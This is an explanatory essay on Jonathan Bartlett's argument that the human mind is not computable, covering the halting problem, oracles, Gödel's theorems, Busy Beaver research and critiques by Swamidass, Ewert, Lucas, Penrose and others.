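# Criticisms of Jonathan Bartlett's argument that the mind is not computable, and of the Bradley Center's program

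## Bartlett's case that the mind is not a computer program

Jonathan Bartlett, a programmer and writer, argues that human problem-solving includes something no computer program can do. He makes two linked arguments that draw on computability theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with which problems a program could solve if it had unlimited time and memory. The first starts from the fact that no program can always tell whether another program will ever finish. Bartlett thinks people do not share this limit, and he proposes to model the mind as a computer with an extra device attached that supplies the missing answers. His second argument is that computers only derive theorems from axioms, the statements mathematicians take as starting points, while people come up with new axioms.

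Attempts to use mathematical logic to prove that the mind differs from machines are older than Bartlett's work. The best-known are by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose.

### The author and the texts

Bartlett is Research and Education Director of the Blyth Institute, a think tank in Oklahoma. The institute launched a journal in 2018, with Bartlett as associate editor and his colleague Eric Holloway, an electrical and computer engineer, as managing editor, according to Mind Matters' *The Human Mind from a Computer Science Perspective* (2018). Bartlett often writes for Mind Matters, the news site of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. His author page there, Mind Matters' *Jonathan Bartlett*, lists many articles on programming topics such as build automation and object-oriented code, as well as articles on self-driving cars, copyright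 and the mathematics of infinity.

Bartlett first set out the case in "Using Turing Oracles in Cognitive Models of Problem-Solving", a chapter in a 2014 volume that he co-edited for the institute's press. Holloway summarised the chapter for general readers in Mind Matters' *Human intelligence as a halting oracle* (2018). In 2019 Bartlett answered a reader's question about the site's scepticism towards AI in the Mind Matters essay *Why I Doubt That AI Can Match the Human Mind*. His *Causal Capabilities of Teleology and Teleonomy in Life and Evolution* (2023), in the journal *Organon F*, restated parts of the case for philosophers. This account draws on the essay and Holloway's summary, with details from the 2023 article, but not on the chapter itself.

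### The halting problem

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. Such a device, now called a Turing machine, can do whatever an ordinary computer program can do, and it has become the standard mathematical model of a program. A problem is computable if some Turing machine always finishes with the right answer.

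The halting problem is the task of determining, for any given program, whether it will eventually halt or run forever. This is easy for some programs. One that counts down from ten until it reaches zero will halt, and one that counts up from ten until it reaches zero will run forever. It is harder for a program that checks the whole numbers in order for a counterexample to some conjecture. That program will halt if a counterexample exists and run forever if none does. While it is still running, watching it can't show whether it will ever halt, because it could still stop at the next step.

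Turing proved that no program can do this. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give the proof. Suppose we had a program Halt(P, y) that always reports correctly whether program P halts on input y. Since a program is text, it can take its own text, or any other program's, as input. Now write a second program, Q, which takes a program P and runs Halt(P, P). Q then does the opposite of what Halt reports, looping forever if Halt reports that P halts on its own text and stopping if Halt reports that P runs forever.

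If Q halts when run on its own text, Halt must have predicted that it would, so Q loops forever. If Q runs forever, Halt must have predicted that, so Q stops. Both cases are contradictory, so Halt cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but not methods that work for many of them. Bartlett gives two examples. A program can check whether a loop's counter is moving away from the value that would end the loop. It can also check whether another program has been in exactly the same state twice, since a deterministic program that does so will loop forever. In 1953 the logician Henry Rice extended the result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No program can tell in every case whether another program has such a property.

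### Oracles

Three years after introducing his machines, Turing imagined adding to one of them a device, now called an oracle, that answers questions no Turing machine can answer in general. The machine runs as usual, but at certain steps it queries the oracle and receives the correct answer. Turing did not explain how such a device might work. He didn't need to, because he used it to compare unsolvable problems by asking which of them would become solvable if one had the answers to another.

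A halting oracle correctly answers the halting problem for every ordinary program. A machine equipped with one would be super-Turing, meaning it could do what no Turing machine can. But the argument with Halt and Q also applies to machines with the oracle, and shows that none of them can solve the halting problem for all such machines.

Bartlett takes this to show that mathematics covers more than what can be computed. A function that no program can compute may still have an exact definition, and mathematicians can prove things about it. He concludes that a scientific model of the mind may contain such a function without being vague or mystical.

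### Formal systems and Gödel's theorem

Bartlett's other argument relies on a result from logic. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, precise enough that a program could check every proof line by line. One of the usual axioms for arithmetic is that every whole number has a successor. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial.

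Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931. In its modern form, it states that any consistent formal system with mechanically checkable axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement neither provable nor refutable. Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about proofs. He then built an arithmetical statement G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". Suppose the system did prove G. The system could check that proof, so it could also prove that G has a proof. That is the denial of G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which is what G states, so G is true. A mathematician may add G to the axioms, but the enlarged system then has an unprovable truth of its own, as does every further system extended this way.

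Gödel's theorem and the halting problem are closely related. If a formal system proved only truths and settled, for every program P, whether P halts, a machine could solve the halting problem by generating the system's proofs in order of length until it reached one that ends in "P halts" or "P never halts". Turing showed that no machine can solve the halting problem, so no such system exists. Any fixed set of true axioms that a program can work with therefore leaves some halting questions open, which is why Bartlett can move so freely from discussing programs to discussing axioms.

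### The argument from halting

Bartlett writes that a computer without outside information has trouble determining whether almost any program with loops will finish, short of running it to the end. A programmer can often tell by looking. A programmer who notices a trait that marks a program as halting or non-halting can write a test for it, which the computer then applies faster than any person could. But on Bartlett's account, someone had to notice the trait first. He describes adding such a test as adding an axiom to the program.

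Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

1. No Turing machine can tell, for every program, whether it halts.
2. People can tell whether programs halt, and they do not appear to be subject to the same limit.
3. So human problem-solving appears to include a step that no Turing machine can perform.
4. An oracle is a precise mathematical model of such a step.
5. So it is reasonable to model the mind as a machine with a halting oracle.

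The argument depends on the second premise. To support the third, that premise must mean that people can get right a set of cases that no single program could cover. It isn't enough that people get many cases right, because programs do too. In his summary, Holloway argues this way using what he calls partial halting oracles, which handle only some programs, but a set that no Turing machine can handle.

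Bartlett doubts that a program could discover the telling traits for itself. He relies on a principle he credits to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, that "torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime". Bartlett argues that a program that rearranges what it already contains will not generally produce new code that solves problems outside the classes it was built for. Trial and error can add some information, but very slowly. On his formula, the information gained grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so a billion attempts yield fewer than 30 bits. He argues that new problems arrive from outside, regardless of what the program is equipped to solve, though he does not say that a program can never find a new class of solutions by chance.

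Holloway's Mind Matters piece connects the halting problem to invention in general. In its example, an entrepreneur who wants the next great piece of software describes the desired result to a computer and has it search all possible programs for one that fits. Infinitely many of these programs never halt, and the search can get stuck on any of them. Running the programs in turns avoids this but is very slow. A halting oracle would rule out the programs that never halt in advance. Holloway suggests that if human inventors find working solutions faster than such a search could, an oracle might be the best explanation.

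One cannot work out beforehand what an oracle will answer, so one cannot test a theory of this kind by comparing each prediction with each result. Bartlett replies that science already handles this problem in the study of randomness. Researchers cannot predict the individual values of a random process, but they can check whether the values as a group have the expected distribution. Similarly, he says, one might predict how often non-computable steps occur, or under what conditions.

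### The argument from axioms

The 2019 essay discusses axioms at greater length than oracles. Bartlett defines an axiom as a foundational truth that cannot be proven within the system in which it operates, and a theorem as a truth we know through axioms. He grants that computers handle theorems better than people do "by several orders of magnitude". But in his view they cannot establish an axiom, however fast they become. Researchers in AI find the axioms that a class of problems requires and then have the machine work out the consequences.

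Bartlett argues that the researchers will never find a "super-axiom" from which everything else follows. He describes progress in AI as somewhat like a search for deeper axioms, in which one generation starts from A, B and C, and the next finds more fundamental axioms D, E and F, from which A, B and C follow as theorems. He says the reasoning behind the halting problem shows that this search has no final axiom, but he leaves out a step. A finished, mechanically usable set of axioms that settled everything would also settle every halting question, which no program can do.

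The argument then has this form:

1. A computer derives theorems from axioms that people supply, and never supplies an axiom itself.
2. No super-axiom exists from which all the other axioms follow, so no fixed supply will ever be enough.
3. People have gone on supplying new axioms throughout the history of science and mathematics, and show no sign of running out.
4. So the mind differs from a computer in kind, and not merely in speed or size.

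Turing made a similar observation in 1947, which Copeland (2008) quotes in *The Mathematical Objection*. Turing said that no machine can separate the provable formulae of a system from the unprovable ones, but that a mathematician faced with the same task "would search around and find new methods of proof". Copeland asks whether, given unlimited mathematicians, paper and time, a machine could compute the sequence of new methods that the mathematicians would produce. Bartlett's third premise supports his conclusion only if the answer is no.

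Bartlett's main example is the well-ordering of the natural numbers, the principle that every non-empty set of natural numbers has a smallest member. The principle fails for the integers, because the negative numbers go down forever. It belongs to second-order logic, where statements can cover all sets or properties of things as well as the things themselves. First-order logic covers only the things themselves, so it can only approximate the principle, using a separate axiom for each set that a formula can describe. Most sets of numbers have no such formula, so the approximation leaves them out.

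According to Bartlett, so-called second-order logic processors work by this kind of imitation. They pick out some second-order statements, reduce them to first-order ones and process those. He compares this with giving a computer a list of halting traits, because in both cases people have found the truth first and put it in a form the machine can use. He then challenges the reader to imagine how any program could establish the well-ordering principle without relying on another piece of second-order logic. Logicians have proved the related result that no mechanical proof system can derive all the valid statements of second-order logic and only those, whereas such systems exist for first-order logic.

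Bartlett guesses that computers have trouble with both halting and second-order logic because computers break down at infinity. A program that never halts goes through infinitely many steps, and a second-order statement requires infinitely many comparisons. He believes people have a grasp of infinity that lets them add a new axiom when they need one.

Bartlett also distinguishes two kinds of axiom. Some are already implicit in a system although nobody can deduce them from it, and he counts the earlier examples among these. Others set the system's ground rules, and non-Euclidean geometry is an example of changing them. Euclid's axioms imply that exactly one parallel to a straight line passes through any point not on the line. Nineteenth-century mathematicians assumed instead that there are many parallels, or none, and obtained new geometries that are as consistent as Euclid's. Since deduction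 from Euclid's axioms cannot lead to the denial of one of them, the mathematicians had to step outside the system, which Bartlett believes computers never do.

The essay answers the objection that people may also have a fixed set of axioms, and only seem to discover new ones because they get better at putting the old ones into words. In that case people would eventually run out, and computers might catch up. Bartlett accepts that this is possible, but points out that it would also mean the end of science and mathematics. He takes the history of both as evidence that people will keep finding axioms, and regards the discoveries made so far as real additions.

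### How much Bartlett claims

Bartlett limits his subject to cognitive ability. He sets aside consciousness and emotion, which he mentions as further hurdles for anyone who expects AI to equal human intelligence, so his argument does not depend on whether a machine could feel anything. He does not offer a proof, and he is more guarded about humans than about computers. He writes that humans "appear to be axiom generators", whereas computers are "exclusively theorem generators". This difference in kind is his "primary reason for doubting" that AI can match humans.

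Bartlett and Holloway use stronger wording in an article on research methods that do without naturalism, published in Polish translation as *Nienaturalistyczne metodologie we współczesnej praktyce* (2016). They write that Bartlett's chapter and an earlier paper by Douglas Robertson have shown that one cannot understand the creation of new axioms in naturalistic terms. They also use "axiom" more broadly, applying it to the investor Peter Thiel's advice that founders should look for an important truth on which few people agree with them, so a business idea can count as an axiom just as a principle of arithmetic can.

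In the 2023 article, Bartlett observes that many people roughly equate what material causes can do with what a computer can compute. He adopts this view as a convenient starting point, but allows that one need not accept it in full. Anyone who accepts both this view and the claim that the mind is super-Turing has to conclude that material causes alone do not explain human thought. Bartlett is again cautious about the mind itself, though. After describing the limits of computation, he writes that humans "do not appear to be so limited".

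## Whether people can act as halting oracles

Bartlett's halting argument depends on its second premise, that people do not share the limit Turing found in programs. Critics have mostly responded to Holloway's version of this premise. In September 2018 Holloway defended it on the forum of Peaceful Science, a science and faith organisation founded by the computational biologist S. Joshua Swamidass. In a follow-up thread titled *Eric Holloway*, a participant summed up the position: intelligence is a halting oracle, people have intelligence, and so people are halting oracles.

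### Whether the idea contradicts itself

Swamidass (2018) answered that a halting oracle is "not logically possible". His proof is a shorter version of the one with Halt and Q. In his version, a program g calls a function named halts on itself, then runs forever if the result is that g halts, and halts otherwise.

The contradiction requires that g can call halts and that halts has to be right about g. Both conditions hold if halts is an ordinary program, because any program can include another. But Turing's oracle is not a program. If g calls an oracle, g is a machine with an oracle attached, and a halting oracle only has to be right about ordinary programs. So Swamidass's proof, like Turing's, rules out a computable halting oracle but not a non-computable one.

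Holloway made much the same objection in *Intelligence and Halting Oracles*, the original thread. He said that Swamidass needed a further premise, that Turing machines cover all possible processes, which he named the Total Turing Premise. He added that if anyone had proved this, he would concede that intelligent design (ID) is false. ID is the claim that an intelligent cause explains features of living things better than undirected evolution does. Another post in the thread replied that Turing machines are never mentioned in the proof. But the proof begins by supposing that `halts` is a "total computable function", and a computable function is by definition one that a Turing machine can compute.

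Swamidass allowed an exception for God, writing that if God is more than a computational machine, a program cannot call God "recursively in a way that creates the contradiction". Holloway can claim the same exception for people. If human thought is not computable, no ordinary program can contain a person's judgement, so nobody can write the program g that creates the contradiction for a person. If human thought is computable, somebody could in principle write g, and the person would misjudge whether it halts. We therefore can't apply the proof to people without already knowing whether human thought is computable.

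In *Halting Oracles And Law of information Non Growth*, a forum member called BruceS argued that a thing is logically possible if we can reason about it consistently, and that mathematicians have reasoned consistently about oracles since Turing. The reply was that an oracle requires "some view of infinity" that no finite machine can have. That is a good reason to doubt that a brain could be an oracle, but it doesn't make oracles logically impossible.

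Swamidass's other example concerns satisfiability. A logical formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and it is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes it true. Swamidass imagined a program that takes a very large formula, loops forever if the formula is satisfiable and stops if it isn't. He said no human could tell whether this program halts.

A person may be unable to tell whether a large Boolean formula is satisfiable, but a Turing machine could. A formula with *n* variables has 2^*n* possible assignments, and a program that tries them all will always finish with the right answer. With 300 variables there are more assignments than atoms in the observable universe, so no person or physical computer could check them one at a time. But computability theory allows unlimited time and memory, and a person with unlimited time and paper could check them too. The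 example shows that real people are not complete halting oracles, because a complete one never fails. It doesn't show whether people can do something that Turing machines can't.

### Partial halting oracles

In Mind Matters' *Human Ingenuity vs. the Computer's Halting Problem*, Holloway recalls his early intuition that he could tell whether any program halts by watching it and thinking carefully enough, but he says this is not true. He could not do this for a program that searches for the answer to a problem he cannot solve. He replies to this objection in Mind Matters that people may be partial halting oracles rather than complete ones.

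To show that the idea is coherent, Holloway starts with everything a complete halting oracle can solve and removes one case. He correctly says that the remaining set is still undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every case in it. If a program could, adding the answer to the missing case would make it solve the whole halting problem. The same reasoning works for any finite number of removed cases. Holloway adds that one can remove infinitely many cases and still have an undecidable set, but that depends on which cases one removes, because some infinite removals leave a set that a very short program can handle.

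Some programs set *n* to *a*, keep adding *d* to *n*, and stop as soon as *n* equals *b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *d* is a positive whole number. A detector can tell whether such a program stops by checking whether *b* − *a* is a positive multiple of *d*. A program that starts at 10 and adds 3 until it reaches 100 stops after 30 additions. If the target is 101, the program never stops, because the count jumps from 100 to 103. It also never stops if the target is 4, because the count starts above 4 and only increases. For any program that doesn't fit this pattern, the detector returns "don't know".

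This detector is a few lines of ordinary code, but it never makes a mistake, and it covers infinitely many programs, including infinitely many that run forever. A person who judges some programs correctly and gives up on others could be an oracle of Holloway's kind or could be running a much larger collection of similar detectors. Another participant in the BruceS thread called their dog a partial halting oracle because it doesn't run as hard after a ball thrown uphill, having worked out that the ball will stop.

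One post in that thread claims that settling for partial oracles "obviates the whole argument". This is a little unfair to Holloway, whose definition requires a set of cases that no Turing machine can handle. But he has shown only that such sets exist, not that the programs people can judge form such a set.

Winston Ewert, a computer scientist in the ID movement, thinks people don't act as halting oracles. He studied with Robert Marks at Baylor University and wrote a chapter for the collection *Minding the Brain*, which he discusses in the Mind Matters podcast *Dr. Winston Ewert*. Like Bartlett, he sets consciousness aside and considers only problem-solving. He describes people as "partial halting detectors" running a very sophisticated algorithm, and says he probably disagrees with many of the book's other contributors. He still thinks an algorithm this sophisticated is a problem for materialists.

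Ewert observes that people can settle many halting questions but get stuck on others, as any algorithm would. He gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody had proved when he gave the interview. He suspects that people who see something non-algorithmic in human thought are comparing it with fairly simple existing programs, when they should compare it with any algorithm that could exist. An algorithm that solves some halting problems can always be extended by adding a new pattern to the list of those it detects, just as programs with two counters could be added to the detector above.

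Ewert's last point implies that some program could match any single human success. Bartlett can accept that, since he says that once a person has noticed a telling trait, a computer can test for it. But he denies that a program could keep noticing such traits without help, and the fact that each trait can be added to a program afterwards doesn't show that one fixed program would find them all. To argue that one would, Ewert relies on the resemblance between human limits and algorithmic ones. The resemblance is weaker evidence, because a partial oracle would have limits too. Still, Ewert explains the same successes and failures without assuming a device that nobody has ever observed.

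### What evidence could show

If someone correctly judged whether each of a million difficult programs halts, a program that stored the million answers in a lookup table would do equally well. The existence of such a program is enough to make that set of answers computable. The same is true of every halting verdict that human beings will ever reach, because there will only be finitely many. Calling people super-Turing therefore assumes something about how they would perform on an endless series of cases, with unlimited time and memory.

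Bartlett's side could reply that all science extrapolates from finite data. Astronomers don't explain the motions of the planets with a table of past positions, because the table doesn't predict tomorrow's positions. Bartlett's side could add that a finite record can't prove the mind is computable either. Both replies are fair. But even if we reject the lookup table as a bad explanation, the oracle explanation still has to be better than one based on compact programs with good detectors. Holloway's comparison is a much easier test, because it uses a search that runs every possible program in turns, which is about the slowest search there is and can be beaten without an oracle.

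It is also hard to see how anyone could check an oracle's answers. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, raised this problem about a different proposal, Copeland and Diane Proudfoot's 1999 suggestion that a physical quantity measured with infinite precision might serve as an oracle. In *Machines and Oracles*, Hodges objected to the physics and then asked how anyone could ever verify such a thing.

If someone correctly says that a program halts, we can confirm it by running the program and waiting. To confirm that a program runs forever, we need a proof. If that proof follows from axioms that everyone accepts and that prove nothing false, a computer could also find it, given enough time, by searching through proofs in order of length. So for any fixed set of sound axioms, one program can eventually reach every verdict that people can confirm from them. To go further, people would have to prove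 things from new axioms, or be right without being able to prove it.

This is also a problem for Bartlett's suggestion that researchers could study non-computable steps statistically, as they study random processes. They would need a way to recognise a non-computable step before they could count such steps, whereas a statistician testing dice already knows how often a fair die shows a six.

In *Beyond Physics? On the Prospects of Finding a Meaningful Oracle* (2014), the physicist Taner Edis and the philosopher Maarten Boudry asked what finding an oracle would involve. They were responding to fringe claims such as those of ID, not to Bartlett's model of the mind. They define physicalism as the view that chance and necessity, meaning randomness and algorithmic rules, together best explain all the available data. An oracle that produced the right kind of non-computable function would refute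 this view. Its output would have to be meaningful, as a list of correct halting answers is, because an endless series of coin tosses would almost certainly be non-computable too. Edis and Boudry find no easy way to decide whether a candidate qualifies, but they know of no plausible candidate and conclude that physicalism is very likely correct. They are more open to the possibility of an oracle than Swamidass was, since they think evidence might in principle support one.

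### Programmers and their mistakes

In the article on human ingenuity, Holloway takes his own evidence from programming. He says it is very difficult to prove formally that even simple programs halt, yet programmers routinely write complicated software in which halting matters. He concludes that they seem to have an "inexplicable ability" to solve particular cases of the halting problem. Someone had made a similar argument in the 2018 thread, and the reply was that human intelligence is an unreliable guide, and that people design software to guard against its frequent failures.

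A more basic problem with the argument is that programmers choose what to write. Solving the halting problem means determining, for every possible program, whether it halts. Writing a program that halts is much easier, because programmers can stick to forms that are sure to finish, such as a loop that goes once through a list of customers. A computer can do this too. A program that writes only loops with a fixed number of repetitions can produce halting programs indefinitely. The proof assistant Coq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, accepts a recursive function only if it can verify that the function will finish.

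The fact that people make mistakes doesn't by itself show that they can't be halting oracles, either. A device that gave the right halting answer nine times out of ten for every program, with errors independent from one attempt to the next, would still be super-Turing, because one could ask it the same question many times and take the majority answer. But a Turing machine, by definition, solves a problem only if it always finishes with the right answer. If people may give a wrong answer and correct it later, computers should be allowed to do the same, and a very simple program can then solve the halting problem in this weaker sense.

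The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold each published on this kind of trial-and-error computation in 1965. For halting, the procedure is as follows:

1. Write down "runs forever".
2. Run the program one step at a time.
3. If the program stops, change the answer to "halts".

After a million steps, the procedure's answer is "halts" for a program that stops at step 40, and "runs forever" for both a program that stops at step one billion and a program that never stops. The answer for the billion-step program is wrong and will stay wrong for another 999 million steps, while the other two are correct. For every program, the procedure changes its answer at most once and ends up with the correct one. This doesn't conflict with Turing's theorem, because if a program never stops, the procedure never reaches a step at which it can mark its answer as final.

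So even if people's halting verdicts kept improving with correction, that would not be evidence that people are more than computers. Bartlett's argument works only if people know that their answers are final, in a range of cases that no program can cover.

### The Busy Beaver problem

The best record of people working on halting questions comes from the Busy Beaver game, which Tibor Radó introduced in the early 1960s. The Busy Beaver value S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any two-symbol Turing machine with *n* states (roughly, the lines in its table of rules) takes before halting when started on a blank tape. Anyone who knew S(*n*) could determine whether each such machine halts by running it for that many steps, since a machine still going after that will never stop. So no program can compute S(*n*) for every *n*.

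Finding a value requires dealing with the "holdouts", machines that are still running when the investigator stops waiting. Bringsjord and Clark, in *For Problems Sufficiently Hard . . . AI Needs CogSci* (2006), describe a pattern called a Christmas tree. The machine's head sweeps back and forth over a stretch of tape with two fixed ends and a repeated block in the middle, and each double sweep adds another copy of the block. Proving that the sweep always works this way establishes that the machine never halts. Bringsjord and Clark thought that computers would probably need a model of human visual reasoning to reach larger values. They also noted that people's success with particular machines is compatible with the mind being a computer.

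In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. It took until 2024 to prove that no other five-state machine halts later. The proof, which an online collaboration called BBChallenge reported in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Programs called deciders handled nearly all the machines that never halt. Some deciders look for a repeated pattern. Others search for a simple test that every tape the machine can reach will pass and every halting tape will fail. The deciders failed on about a dozen machines, and people wrote separate proofs for those. The proof assistant Coq checked the whole argument.

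Part of this fits Bartlett's description. People thought up the deciders, and computers then applied them to far more machines than anyone could have examined by hand. But a decider that searches for its own test finds a reason for non-halting that no person has noticed. The proof also follows from ordinary axioms, so a blind search through proofs would eventually have reached the same result.

Nobody has determined the six-state value. BBChallenge's *BB(6)* lists 608 remaining holdouts as of 30 October 2026, treating equivalent machines as one. An earlier version (2026) gave 1,314 for January. On its first run, one new decider settled 113 of the 1,534 machines then left. AI has done a larger share of the work than it did for five states, especially on the last thousand or so holdouts. A related game uses Fractran, a tiny language whose programs are lists of fractions. BBChallenge's *TMBR*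 (2026) records that Jason Yuen used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to prove that all 140 remaining holdouts of one size in that game never halt.

These models run on ordinary computers, and they now do some of the noticing that Bartlett says only people can do. He could reply that the models learned from human mathematics, but that concerns where the ability came from, and his argument requires a limit on what a program can do.

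Ewert cites the Busy Beaver problem to support his own view. He thinks the way people "fizzled out" on larger machines looks like an algorithm reaching its limits. The progress on six states since then suggests that those limits can move, as he would expect if one can always add new detectors. But some holdouts look much harder than the rest. Researchers identified the best-known of these, Antihydra, in June 2024. Whether it halts depends on a sequence that starts at 8, in which each number is one and a half times the previous one, rounded down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, ... Antihydra halts if, at any point, the sequence has included more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

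If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, Antihydra will almost certainly never halt. Researchers call it "probviously" non-halting, but at the end of October they still had no proof. So far, the experts give the same answer as the trial-and-error program, "runs forever", and they too might have to correct it. If people do have a partial halting oracle, it doesn't seem to cover this six-state machine.

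For machines with many more states, the halting question can become a question about the foundations of mathematics. In September 2026 a mathematics blogger, theHigherGeometer (2026), wrote that the smallest known machine whose halting the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle has 549 states. According to a wiki entry quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a researcher used GPT-6 Astra in November to find a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. To know that such a machine runs forever, a person has to know that the axioms are consistent, which for the 549-state machine means relying on something beyond the standard axioms.

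## Whether finding new axioms takes more than computation

In his second argument, Bartlett says that people keep supplying new axioms and that computers never do. Critics have hardly discussed this argument, but they have spent decades on two older ones that also start from Gödel's theorem. Many of those objections apply to Bartlett's argument too.

### Lucas and Penrose

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that every machine corresponds to a formal system, because one can write its starting assumptions as axioms and its operations as rules of inference. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that it can't produce as true. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true, so Lucas concluded that the machine is not an adequate model of the mind. He compared this to a game in which the mechanist, who believes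 that the mind is a machine, has to name a definite machine, and Lucas then points to a truth it can't produce.

Penrose made a related argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He also conjectured that the brain uses a non-computable process that physicists have not yet discovered.

Like Lucas, Bartlett argues from incompleteness that people have an ability no program has, but he claims more about computers. Lucas accepted that a machine could add new axioms, and held only that each machine would still miss some truth that people can see. Bartlett writes in the Mind Matters essay that "the computer is never the supplier of the axiom". He claims less than Lucas about people, since he appeals to the history of science and mathematics and doesn't say that a person can outdo any machine presented to them.

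The older arguments would also refute Bartlett's model of the mind as a computer with a halting oracle. As Copeland points out, Penrose conceded that his reasoning applies "almost without change" to a machine with an oracle. A machine with a halting oracle has its own Gödel sentence, so anyone who can outdo every Turing machine by Gödel's method should be able to outdo that machine as well. Penrose called this conclusion "rather alarming". Bartlett needs an argument that people can outdo Turing machines which doesn't also imply that they can outdo machines with a halting oracle.

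### What people know about a Gödel sentence

Hilary Putnam published the best-known objection in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper, in reply to an earlier version of the argument. Given a machine T, a person can prove that *if* T is consistent, then T's Gödel sentence is true. But T can prove that too. Feferman, in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument*, gives the exact result. Let F be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, the usual first-order axioms for the whole numbers. Let G(F) be its Gödel sentence and Con(F) the statement that F is consistent. Then Peano arithmetic proves

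Con(F) ↔ G(F).

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that F, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, Con(F). So a person can prove more than F can only by knowing that F is consistent, and Gödel's reasoning doesn't supply that knowledge. People may have good grounds for trusting a short list of familiar axioms, but they could hardly check that a program as complicated as a brain is consistent.

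Lucas saw this difficulty and admitted that there is "no absolute proof" of consistency. His reply, which he developed in later work, was that the mechanist has to vouch for the machine's consistency, because an inconsistent system proves every statement and so would be a poor model of a mind. Once the mechanist does so, Lucas can conclude that the machine's Gödel sentence is true. However, if someone gives the machine the same assurance as a new axiom, the machine can draw the same conclusion. Lucas would say that it is then a different machine, but he too has learned something new from the mechanist.

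Paul Benacerraf replied to Lucas in 1967 that the mind might be a machine that cannot identify its own program. A person might then write down their own Gödel sentence without recognising it as theirs. Penrose allowed for this possibility in 1994, when he argued only that mathematicians do not use an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths.

Penrose tried to close the gap with a second argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found more interesting than the first. Suppose a mathematician is equivalent to a formal system F and knows that her own reasoning is sound. If she assumes "I am F", she can infer that F plus this assumption is sound, and therefore that the enlarged system's Gödel sentence is true. But with that assumption she is equivalent to the enlarged system, which cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose blamed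 the contradiction on the assumption that she is F, but Chalmers blamed the premise that she knows she is sound, because that premise leads to a contradiction even if she isn't a machine.

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. He favoured the first option but didn't think his theorem established it. Copeland quotes Gödel's later remark that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, although nobody could prove that it was equivalent. The logician Peter Koellner (2018) found that a formal theory of truth and provability proves Gödel's disjunction but neither proves nor refutes either half.

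This route to Bartlett's conclusion also requires the premise that people could eventually answer every arithmetical question. His claim that people will never run out of axioms isn't enough, because they could keep adding axioms forever without reaching the ones that some questions require.

Feferman's views partly support each side. He thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said that Penrose's argument did nothing to support that view.

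### A program that adds axioms

A short program can do part of what Bartlett reserves for people. It starts from Peano arithmetic (PA) and keeps adding the statement that the system so far is consistent:

- PA₀ = PA
- PA₁ = PA₀ + Con(PA₀)
- PA₂ = PA₁ + Con(PA₁)
- and so on, with PAₙ₊₁ = PAₙ + Con(PAₙ).

If the axioms of PA are true, every statement the program adds is also true, and by Gödel's second theorem none of them can be proved from the axioms of the previous stage. The program therefore produces an endless list of new axioms.

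Bartlett could answer that a person wrote the rule. That is true, but "axiom" then means any rule that a program follows, rather than a statement of arithmetic taken as a starting point. No program can go beyond its axioms in this sense, and a brain that follows physical laws might not be able to either.

The program is still limited, because the system that combines all its stages, PA_ω, cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas discussed a machine with such a "Goedelizing operator" and replied that a mind could take the whole infinite list into account and find a further truth that the machine could not prove. The program's author can do the same by adding Con(PA_ω) as an axiom and starting again. But continuing past infinitely many stages requires a finite description of the stages so far, and no program can pick out all the valid descriptions and only those.

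Turing investigated such paths in 1939. As Feferman explains, Turing proved that for every true statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical test", some path leads to a system that proves it. Statements that a program never halts have this form, but the result doesn't solve the halting problem, because one still has to choose the right path.

One can use Goldbach's conjecture to describe a path, with a program that checks whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. As long as the numbers pass, the program lists the usual stages PA₀, PA₁, PA₂ and so on. If it finds an exception, it lists the stage just *after* the end of the path. The path would then be circular. The system at its end would include the statement of its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

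If we go one stage past the end by adding the axiom that the system at the end is consistent, it follows that the path isn't circular. Goldbach's conjecture then has no exception and is a theorem. But to know that this axiom is safe, we must already know that the path isn't circular, which is to know that the conjecture is true. The proof is very short, and all the difficulty is in choosing the path.

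Turing called the mathematician's contribution at this point "intuition". If people could always recognise the right path, they could settle every halting question, and Bartlett would be right. But Turing's theorem shows only that a suitable path exists, not that people can always recognise it.

Adding Con(F), the statement that a system F is consistent, to F can produce a contradiction even at the first step. Feferman's example adds to PA the false statement that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is this new system. But adding the statement that the new system is consistent produces a contradiction, because that statement implies that PA is consistent too. The rule "add Con(F)" is therefore safe only if someone has chosen a sound system to start from.

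### Well-ordering and second-order logic

Bartlett challenges his readers to imagine a program that establishes the well-ordering of the natural numbers without any other second-order operation. People normally establish it by induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every number has it.

Suppose a set A of natural numbers has no smallest member. Then 0 isn't in A, because it would be the smallest. If none of the numbers from 0 to *n* is in A, then *n* + 1 isn't in A either, because it would be the smallest. By induction no number is in A, so A is empty. Every non-empty set of natural numbers therefore has a smallest member.

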